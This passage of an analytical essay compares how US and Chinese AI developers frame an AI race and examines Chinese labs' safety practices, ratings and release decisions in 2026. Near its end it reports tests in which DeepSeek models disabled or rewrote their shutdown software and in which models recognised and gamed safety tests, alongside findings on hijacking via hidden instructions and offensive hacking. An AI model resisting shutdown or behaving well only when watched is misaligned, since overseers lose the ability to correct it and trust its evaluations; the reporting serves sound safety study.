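Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. He also judged that DeepSeek's V3 was worse than the best American models by a factor of about two, measured in training effort. A model like V3, trained a year after those models, should therefore cost about one-eighth as much (4 × 2 = 8). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and V3's reported cost was about $6 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, V3 cost one-fifth as much, more than the predicted one-eighth. Amodei thought the new development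 was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

He argued that savings like this do not make chips less important, because companies spend the money they save on training better models. AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. From there he described two possible worlds:

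- If China gets the chips, both countries will have such AI. China might then take the lead by devoting more talent and money to military uses.
- If China does not get them, only the United States and its allies will have it, at least for a time. Because AI can help to build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a "durable advantage".

Amodei used all four parts of race framing, although he hedged about the prize and said it was unclear whether such a lead would last. His urgency was also narrower than in most talk of a race. He wanted officials to close the gaps in chip controls quickly but did not ask AI researchers to work faster.

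Amodei did not consider DeepSeek itself an adversary. Its researchers seemed to him to be smart, curious people who wanted to make useful technology, but he called them "beholden to an authoritarian government". Liang's statements cannot refute Amodei's argument, because the Chinese state could use what Liang builds even if he has no wish to defeat anyone.

Amodei has kept to this position. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he listed the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he feared might use AI to seize power, though he also included democracies and AI companies. *The China AI panic misses what history keeps teaching us* (2026), a hostile newspaper column, quotes him as comparing the sale of advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

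### OpenAI's proposals to Washington

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the US government its proposals for a national AI plan. They mention China more than 30 times and bring it into every policy request, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). OpenAI wanted American AI "built on democratic principles" to prevail over authoritarian AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. It used this contrast to justify requests for faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and looser copyright rules.

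The Wire China quotes OpenAI as warning that without access to copyrighted training data, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". OpenAI is vaguer than Amodei about what would end the race. ChinaTalk quotes it as saying that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", which gives a date but no event that would end the contest.

OpenAI has used one argument for so many requests that it seems to have chosen the argument partly for its audience. Transformer also recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Altman may still have believed what he said, since people often believe arguments that benefit them.

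In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million. One of its stated aims is to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, OpenAI's Dean Ball urged the US government to create "regulatory risk" around the use of Chinese open-weight models rather than ban them outright. *Kimi K3 moment should prompt some to rethink AI's future* (2026), an editorial in the state-owned China Daily, quotes him as conceding that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. It accuses the American labs of wanting protection from competition. In the quoted remarks, Ball names a rival but does not describe a race to a specific goal. His proposal would affect which models customers use more than who builds AGI first.

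### Americans who reject a race to AGI

In December 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, objected to the race metaphor. He said a race implies a zero-sum contest with a finish line, while technology and knowledge spread to many people at once.

Others keep the word "race" but change its meaning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, President Trump's former lead adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Nvidia told officials that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, a policy that would also increase Nvidia's chip sales.

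Sacks still describes a contest with a named rival and a prize, and he used DeepSeek's success to argue for less regulation. But in his account no win is final, because customers can change suppliers. His idea of winning is close to Tsai's in that both men care about who uses the technology, though they differ mainly over whose technology it should be.

### The statements compared

Each row takes one occasion or document, so the date and source apply to every cell in it unless the cell names another.

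| Speaker and date | Source | Named rival | Finish line | Decisive prize | Need to hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, 20 May 2026 | Wu | US labs, as the standard to reach | None; progress is gradual | None; leads are temporary | Weak; a year's delay is bearable |
| Tang, 10 January 2026 | ChinaTalk | The United States; other Chinese labs | None | None | Yes; a failure can cost half a year |
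| Lin, 10 January 2026 | ChinaTalk | The United States, especially OpenAI | None | None | No |
| Yang, 10 January 2026 | ChinaTalk | OpenAI, in benchmark results | None | None; civilisation as a whole gains | Only a refusal to stop |
| Eddie Wu, early 2025 | ChinaTalk, April 2025 | None | AGI | A huge industry, with no single winner | None stated |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Amodei | China | AI smarter than almost all humans, in 2026–27 | A possible "durable advantage" | Yes, in enforcing chip controls |
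| OpenAI, March 2025 | Transformer, May 2026 | China | Vague; China might overtake by 2030 (ChinaTalk, April 2025) | Democratic or authoritarian AI prevails | Yes, in building data centres |
| Ball of OpenAI, July 2026 | China Daily, 20 July 2026 | Chinese open-weight models | None | None stated | None stated |

Most of the Chinese leaders named an American rival, so their rows would look different if that were the only criterion. The clearest contrast with the US developers is in the "decisive prize" column, because none of the Chinese leaders expected the first company to reach AGI to shut the others out.

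The comparison is also uneven because OpenAI wrote its proposals to persuade a government, while Tang, Lin and Yang were talking to researchers. A fairer comparison would use what DeepSeek or Zhipu tells officials in Beijing, but no such documents are public. Liang met the premier, Li Qiang, and Xi in early 2025, but nobody outside those meetings knows whether he talked about beating the US.

### Would a lead last?

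Amodei and Liang both think AI will help build better AI, but only Amodei expects this to make a lead decisive.

Suppose an American lab's best model doubles in ability every six months and a Chinese lab follows the same path six months later. If the American model scores 2 today, the Chinese one scores 1. Two years later the scores are 32 and 16. The American lead has grown from 1 point to 16, but the Chinese lab is still six months behind. The delay stays the same even if progress speeds up, as long as both labs take the same steps at the same pace.

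A chip shortage or copying can break that condition. A Chinese lab with too few chips to repeat each step on time falls further behind, which is what Amodei wants export controls to achieve. But if the lab can learn from the leader's results without repeating all the failed experiments, it catches up. Legal scholars writing for Lawfare emphasise this second effect, arguing that AI knowledge leaks so easily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors.

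A leader could also use a large temporary advantage to do something irreversible. Amodei's concern is military dominance, so the American lead would only have to last long enough to change the balance of power. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that it would, and points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested one four years after the first American test, but four years would be a very long time in AI.

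Liang did not really answer this argument. His reasons for thinking that leads fade come from ordinary business, where competitors copy a product and push down its price. He may be right about that and still be wrong about a period in which AI improves itself very quickly, when a 12-month delay would matter far more than it does today.

### Why Americans talk about China more than about each other

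Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks the real race to AGI is between American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the story of a US–China race for dominance is "nearly exclusively promoted in the West".

If he is right, US labs' most immediate rivals are in their own country, as Tang says is true of Zhipu, Qwen and Kimi. The US and Chinese companies differ in what they want from their governments. OpenAI can ask Washington for electricity, data and lighter regulation to help America defeat China, but it can hardly ask for help defeating Anthropic. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done.

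Chinese companies gain less from making the same argument at home. OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially sell in China, so sales there depend mainly on beating other Chinese companies. The main obstacle the United States creates for them is a shortage of chips. Liang does talk of a race when he discusses that shortage, an issue on which DeepSeek's interests and the state's coincide.

### Reasons to distrust the milder language

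ChinaTalk pointed out that a follower has reason to hope the race is far from over. Someone a year behind cannot easily tell investors that the first company to reach AGI will take everything. Liang believes that leads are temporary, and someone in his position needs investors to believe it too.

The same reasoning applies to the leaders, who gain if officials believe that the contest is close and the prize is enormous. Each side's position serves its interests, so self-interest cannot show which is correct. It would be more informative if a developer changed its position after gaining or losing the lead. For example, the follower explanation would look much stronger if DeepSeek or Moonshot took a clear lead and its founder then began to talk about a durable advantage.

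Leaders of Chinese AI companies may also want to avoid provoking anyone. A promise to beat the United States would be unlikely to help Alibaba and Tencent get off American lists. Beijing's public position also discourages such talk. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not engage in "unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's Believer dismisses this as diplomatic language meant to calm Americans.

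Fear of offending Washington explains what Liang said at his investor meeting less well, because he was speaking in private. His audience included people who might have welcomed a patriotic story, and he told them one about chips but not about AGI. This is some evidence that the difference from US developers is real, although the transcript is unauthenticated and a cautious founder might expect a leak.

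The Believer's reply also has a weakness. If a Chinese official's talk of rivalry shows that China is racing, and a denial shows that it is hiding the race, then only conduct could count against the theory, and no statement could.

#### Conduct

Ordinary competition could explain the conduct that looks like racing, such as Moonshot's frequent releases, Liang's search for more chips and the alleged distillation of American models. A company that only wanted to keep its customers would also release models often and try to learn from the best ones.

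Publishing weights is better evidence because it helps distinguish between the two explanations. A company that believed in a winner-takes-all prize would be foolish to give its best model to every competitor, including American ones such as Cursor. However, a company that believed it was in a race might still publish its weights if it were behind, because it would lose little by giving away a model that wasn't quite the best, and free models reduce the leaders' income. A better test would be whether a Chinese company published a model that was clearly ahead of everyone else's.

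Spending is harder to interpret. ChinaTalk's Skeptic compared Alibaba's planned spending on AI and cloud infrastructure, about $17.5 billion a year, with Amazon's capital spending of $77.8 billion in 2024. The Believer replied that Chinese companies would build larger clusters if they could buy the chips. The Skeptic then cited an estimate that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, scattered across small clusters that often stood partly idle. That suggests poor coordination, which is hard to reconcile with a determined national race to AGI.

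### The dispute over Chinese policy

Scholars who disagree about the race mostly study the Chinese government, whose aims may differ from those of the companies. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, argued that the country's leaders had not made AGI a national target and that most of the influential policy advisers did not think it was imminent. It said the government wanted businesses to use AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports, and it found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

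Later policy documents mostly fit this account. Transformer found no mention of AGI in the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's AI strategy. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention general AI, but its only commitment is to "explore development paths" towards it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

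The Chinese term for AGI causes some of the confusion, because it can also mean "general-purpose AI". The Politburo, the party's top leadership body, used the term in 2023. A few months later, an article in the party's newspaper explained it as AI that can do several kinds of task. ChinaTalk's Skeptic adds that when the industry ministry funded "AGI" projects, it described data centres with just 1,024 chips.

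In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype. Qian suggests that one should decide what "AGI" means and who "China" is before asking whether China takes AGI seriously.

#### The case that China is racing

People who think China is racing can also cite official statements. In 2017 the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In October 2018 Xi ordered the country to take the "high ground" in core AI technologies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Gao Wen, the head of a major state laboratory, wrote in February 2025 that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition" and that the world was passing from weak to strong AI.

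Gao's article comes closest to American race framing, because it links great-power competition to a more general kind of AI, but Gao advises the leadership and does not set policy. Xi's order shows that he wants China to lead, but not that he expects a single decisive breakthrough. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cautions that outsiders cannot see Beijing's deliberations, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive rule changes.

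David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, treats the race as a fact and computing power as China's weak point. He cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. He writes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek call the chip shortage the main limit on "their ambitions to dominate AI". They have complained about chips, but "dominate" is Feith's word. Lin said he would be satisfied without being the best in the world.

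*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an article from the research firm Rhodium Group, falls between the two camps. It describes a zero-sum view of technology in Beijing, Washington and company boardrooms, but finds that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would mean.

The American government talks about a race much more openly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. The following year, the White House said in its AI plan that it was "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win.

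#### How strong the critics' case is

The critics' publications are not fully independent of one another, because several rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh. He wrote the Wire China article with Loke and co-authored the research behind Transformer's article. Other works quote him for their main point. A review by He and Heeks (2025) of a wider literature on the idea of an "AI cold war" found similar objections, including that the idea exaggerates China's abilities and serves technology and defence companies.

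In April 2025, ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better case, especially about government policy, though it acknowledged that founders such as Liang and Yang dream of AGI. It also listed signs that would change its assessment, such as the government or major investors concentrating resources and changing their tone.

Some of that evidence is now out of date. The Skeptic pointed out that no major Chinese start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, apart from DeepSeek, whose value was uncertain. In 2026 DeepSeek raised more than twice that amount in a single funding round. But only 2% of the money came from the state AI fund, so the round was far from a national programme.

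Loke argued in more recent work on openness, written with Graylin and colleagues in July 2026, that Beijing's support for sharing AI implicitly rejects an arms race in which a lead of a few months is decisive. The commerce ministry's draft export controls of October make that argument harder to maintain.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also finds it "far from clear" that the two countries are racing. One reason it gives is that neither has shown the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China's draft controls and the new US limits on renting chips abroad weaken that reason too. Reuters had earlier reported that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

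Ó hÉigeartaigh has warned that talk of an AI race could be self-fulfilling. For example, the US restricts China's access to chips because it fears a Chinese lead, and the Chinese government responds by demanding self-sufficiency and protecting its own technology. Americans can then cite that response as evidence that China was racing all along, even if the response began as a defence.

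## What their view of the US lead does to safety decisions

A company does not have to believe in a race to release a dangerous model. It may simply lack the chips or staff to test the model properly. Some people in the Chinese AI industry blame US chip limits for exactly this. Their argument amounts to a chain of four steps:

1. A Chinese company is behind and wants to catch up.
2. It has little computing power to spare after serving its customers and training its next model.
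3. It therefore spends less of that power on safety tests.
4. It publishes the weights, which it cannot recall if someone later discovers a danger.

There is good evidence for most of the chain. Chinese leaders admit they are behind, Lin said serving customers used up most of his team's compute, and most of the companies publish at least some of their models. The third step is doubtful, since a company might instead test little because it doesn't think testing matters.

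### Safety as compliance

Conversations that Graylin and colleagues had in Shanghai in July 2026 support that second explanation. Contacts close to Chinese regulators told them that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. The Chinese word, *anquan* (安全), covers both safety and security. Labs followed the government's rules, which they already found burdensome, and generally did not treat safety as their own research priority.

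Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off, was largely absent from the labs' priorities, although some Chinese safety institutes had begun to take it seriously. Officials also paid little attention to biological and chemical weapons. If the rules are mainly about forbidden content, a lab can follow them all without checking whether its model would help someone make a pathogen.

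These contacts are anonymous, but the leaders' own words give a similar impression. ChinaTalk noted that the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four-hour meeting with investors, and suggested that he may be less worried about them than others are. His silence is weak evidence of his views, since investors chose many of the topics and the transcript may be incomplete. It is better evidence that nobody in the room, including people about to invest billions of yuan, thought the subject important enough to raise.

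At AGI-Next, Yang Zhilin described danger as something to overcome. He quoted a conversation with Kimi, the model made by his company, Moonshot. According to ChinaTalk's summary, Kimi's side of it included the line "we cannot allow fear to bring progress to a halt". Yang evidently agreed, and would presumably say the same if Moonshot were ahead of the US labs.

Tencent's AI chief, Yao, seems more worried. Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), a Swedish article on Chinese companies' efforts to limit hacking, cites a report in The Decoder. According to the report's headline, he believes that AI bioweapons are coming but that closing off models is not the answer. Of the possible remedies, closing off models would burden open developers most.

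### Promises and public institutions

Chinese companies had made safety promises long before 2026. Zhipu was among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, signed a separate set of commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They agreed, among other things, to test models for dangerous behaviour and have staff responsible for safety.

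The Seoul signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Zhipu had not done so as of June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). By signing, Zhipu showed it was willing to be associated with such promises, but it missed the deadline for the one that is easiest to check.

DeepSeek published some test results in its Nature paper on R1. It rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that the filters on its service made R1 considerably safer. People who download R1 do not get those filters.

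The Chinese government has also begun to discuss AI risks beyond content. In his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi warned that AI was "advancing at a staggering speed" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Paul Triolo, who wrote part of Graylin and colleagues' report, recalls a leading safety researcher joking that Xi's comments "could have been written by me".

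China has no single body that tests the most capable models before release. Triolo thinks the government-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest in technical skill. It trains large models itself, so its researchers know how training can hide or create a fault, and its OpenCompass system runs hundreds of benchmarks. But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand a company's model before release, or that its findings affect the regulators' approval. The laboratory also competes with the companies whose models it would judge.

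Other tests are voluntary or have a narrower focus. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a programme in which a state research academy invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July. The academy would then issue certificates and publish the results. In July, Chinese authorities also started work on a national safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions two risks, data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which fits what Graylin heard about official priorities.

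### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The experts used evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top scores on a scale from 0 to 4. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists the companies that did not answer the survey.

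| Place | Company | Country | Result | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | US | 2.66 | Yes |
| 2 | OpenAI | US | 2.28 | Yes |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | Yes |
| 4 | Meta | US | Pass | Yes |
| 5 | Zhipu | China | Pass | Yes |
| 6 | Alibaba | China | Pass | No |
| 7 | xAI | US | Fail | No |
| 8 | DeepSeek | China | Fail | No |
| 9 | Mistral | France | Fail | No |

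The four companies that did not answer the survey ranked last, so differences in disclosure may explain part of the gap in grades. A company that tested carefully but told nobody would get a poor grade. The Future of Life Institute credited Zhipu with being more open than other Chinese companies and with building some safety research into its products. It praised Alibaba for reporting more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, but found nothing to praise at DeepSeek.

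None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework at the time. The institute attributed their ratings mostly to Chinese regulation. It described a strategy of leaving highly advanced AI entirely to the government as "complete passivity". No company in any country scored above a C- for protection against catastrophic loss of control.

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis checked 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and could find published safety results for only 31. Only nine of the models had results by launch. The share is probably higher for the most important models, because the total includes many releases, such as the numerous sizes of Alibaba's Qwen. SemiAnalysis looked only at published results, so the companies may also have run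 tests that they kept private.

### What the tests found

In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026), the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared Zhipu's open model with American ones. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of 10 longer tasks that required it to develop a working software attack and stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

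GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. Attacks tailored to each model worked sooner on GLM-5.2 than on closed American models, but later than on the other open models.

CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with their companies' filters on, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Zhipu uses on its service. This comparison is realistic for people who download the model, but it may make Zhipu's service look less safe than it is. CAISI also warned that users can train an open model to stop refusing requests, so its results show only what someone can get by prompting the model without retraining it.

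Two weeks later, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published a joint test of Kimi K3. K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks or attempting offensive operations (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of 10 attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven.

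The network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of its target. With their filters switched off, the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. K3 was therefore much less capable of harm than those models, but it was also less restrained once someone had downloaded it.

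Chinese organisations have tested DeepSeek's models for loss of control. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with many members from Tsinghua University, put V4.1 Flash through 34 tests in October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that, when warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of trials. The figure fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, but a user who forgets that instruction would still have a problem. Fangcun thought the model's drive to finish its task could override caution, a less alarming explanation than a wish to survive.

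In late November, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). For this behaviour at least, the difference shows how much protection users lose when they download the model and run it without those guardrails.

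These figures may not predict what the models do in ordinary use, because any model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would look safer than it is. Fangcun said V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within months Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing they were being tested to noticing nearly as often as American models.

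### Releases that companies delayed or changed

Moonshot released K3's weights as planned, four days after the two government institutes reported that the model's safeguards did not prevent offensive hacking. The institutes had also found K3 well below the best American models, so Moonshot's managers may have considered the additional danger small. They did not publicly give this as a reason.

The clearest case of a delay came a few weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August Zhipu warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu used the time to evaluate the model with selected security partners and published its scores on two hacking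 benchmarks. Zhipu had reported no such scores for GLM-5.2 in June.

Two weeks is long enough to find some faults and warn the makers of vulnerable software, though probably too short to redesign a model. The announcement was also good publicity because it presented GLM-5.3 to customers as powerful. But Zhipu accepted a real competitive disadvantage, since competitors were releasing models every few weeks.

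Moonshot and Tencent instead changed what their models could do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported on 24 October that Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the company released in early November. Tencent said it had removed Hy4's ability to attack while keeping its ability to defend, according to Techkoll. According to one report Techkoll cites, Tencent trained the model on limited cybersecurity data.

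Leaving attack knowledge out of a model suits open models better than teaching them to refuse. A model that has learned to refuse still knows how to carry out the attack, and a little further training can remove the refusals. If the developer left the knowledge out, an attacker has to find suitable data and train the model on it. However, attack and defence overlap, because a defender must find a flaw before fixing it, so the companies' claims to have separated the two need independent testing.

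No Chinese company is publicly known to have abandoned a finished model, or withheld one indefinitely, for safety reasons. Several Chinese models are closed, but their developers give commercial reasons for that.

### DeepSeek's sliding scale

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that makes the gap with other companies part of the decision to release a model. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will assign a model to one of three tiers in each area, so a model could be in the lowest tier for biological risks and the highest for cyberattacks.

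| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier, including closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

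DeepSeek will test models intended for open release without the filters it uses on its own service, which addresses the weakness Concordia had measured. Liu (2026) adds in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that a committee of at least seven people must approve the release of weights in the two higher tiers. Its members come from departments such as management, security, law and product development, with outside experts when necessary. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

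A model's tier depends on how capable other developers' models are. Suppose the strongest open model scores 50 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 60 is in L2 and needs special approval. If Moonshot then publishes a model that scores 65, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1, although it is as dangerous as before.

The rule is sensible in that withholding DeepSeek's model protects few people if attackers can already download a better one from Moonshot. But it also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else. If several companies adopted it, each could release a slightly stronger model after an L2 review, and every release would raise the L1 threshold for the others. The ordinary safety tests still apply in L1, so how much the rule weakens protection depends on how strict those tests are.

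L3 would rarely apply to a company several months behind the frontier, so being behind reduces scrutiny even without a shortage of chips. Being behind also has a safety benefit, because the company can see what happened when others released models with similar abilities. CAISI judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. OpenAI's experience is only a partial guide, because OpenAI could still change its filters or cut off a user, while Zhipu had given its model away.

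### Do chip limits make labs careless?

The people who blamed chip limits told Graylin and colleagues that the United States would let Chinese labs have more computing power if it really cared about safety. One way to check whether the shortage makes labs cut corners is to look at the cost of testing. In the simulated network attack, the testers gave K3 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, or up to a billion in total. Even at Moonshot's full output price of $15 per million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $15,000. A hundred tests of that size would cost $1.5 million, less than a thousandth of the $2 billion Moonshot raised in May 2026.

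This leaves out expensive parts of safety work, such as hiring specialists, building test environments and retraining a model to fix problems the tests find. A company with enough money can also be short of chips. Moonshot had to turn away subscribers in K3's first week, so any chip used for testing was unavailable to serve customers. The shortage is a plausible reason for doing less safety research, but it is a poor excuse for skipping basic tests and does not explain why a company would keep its results private.

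The ratings don't fit the argument well either. xAI and Mistral can buy Nvidia's chips but still failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment. Zhipu has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, yet it scored better than Alibaba and DeepSeek. Nine companies are too few to rule out an effect from access to chips, but other differences between them matter more.

The order of events in 2026 also counts against a simple version of the claim. Washington tightened the limits on renting chips abroad in November. Between August and December, Zhipu delayed a release, Moonshot and Tencent curbed their models' hacking abilities, and DeepSeek wrote its policy. More capable models and several hacking incidents had given the companies new reasons to be careful, which seem to have influenced them more than the chip supply did, at least in the short run.

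The argument is a clever bargaining position because it uses an American concern as a reason to grant what Chinese companies already want. It would be more convincing with a promise to reserve some of the additional chips for testing. Without that promise, a company could use the chips to train a larger model, as Liang told investors he would like to do, and that model would need more testing than the last. Several of Graylin's contacts also voiced unprompted support for an international standard for safety evaluation, which is a better sign of good faith because a testing standard would not bring them any chips.

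### American companies and the reasons not to stop

American developers have larger safety teams and publish more, but the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous limit. Some had made such a pause depend on what competitors do. This closely resembles DeepSeek's tiers, although the American companies apply the idea to their own most advanced work, where there is no earlier experience to rely on.

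Those competitors need not be Chinese, since OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other. But American companies and officials can cite China in public, as OpenAI and David Sacks both did to argue for lighter regulation. When GLM-5.2 appeared in June 2026, the US government was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5 safely, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The most serious argument against slowing down is that delaying an American model protects people less if a similar Chinese one is available to download. That argument was weaker for those two models than it looked, because GLM-5.2 was months behind the best American models at hacking.

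China's progress did not stop American companies from slowing down that autumn. Liu reports that OpenAI said on 18 November it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei saying the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Liu describes it as a delay to the start of training.

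Amodei's statements also come closest of any developer's to a full race framing. He can hold both positions because a leader can use part of its lead to be careful. If Chinese models are seven months behind, a six-week delay uses up about a fifth of the American lead. Amodei also called for the US government to be able to pause training, which would keep Anthropic from having to stop while its American competitors continued.

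A company that is behind has no lead that would give it extra time for safety testing. But Liang told investors that DeepSeek could survive being a year late, and if so, a few more weeks of testing would do it very little harm.
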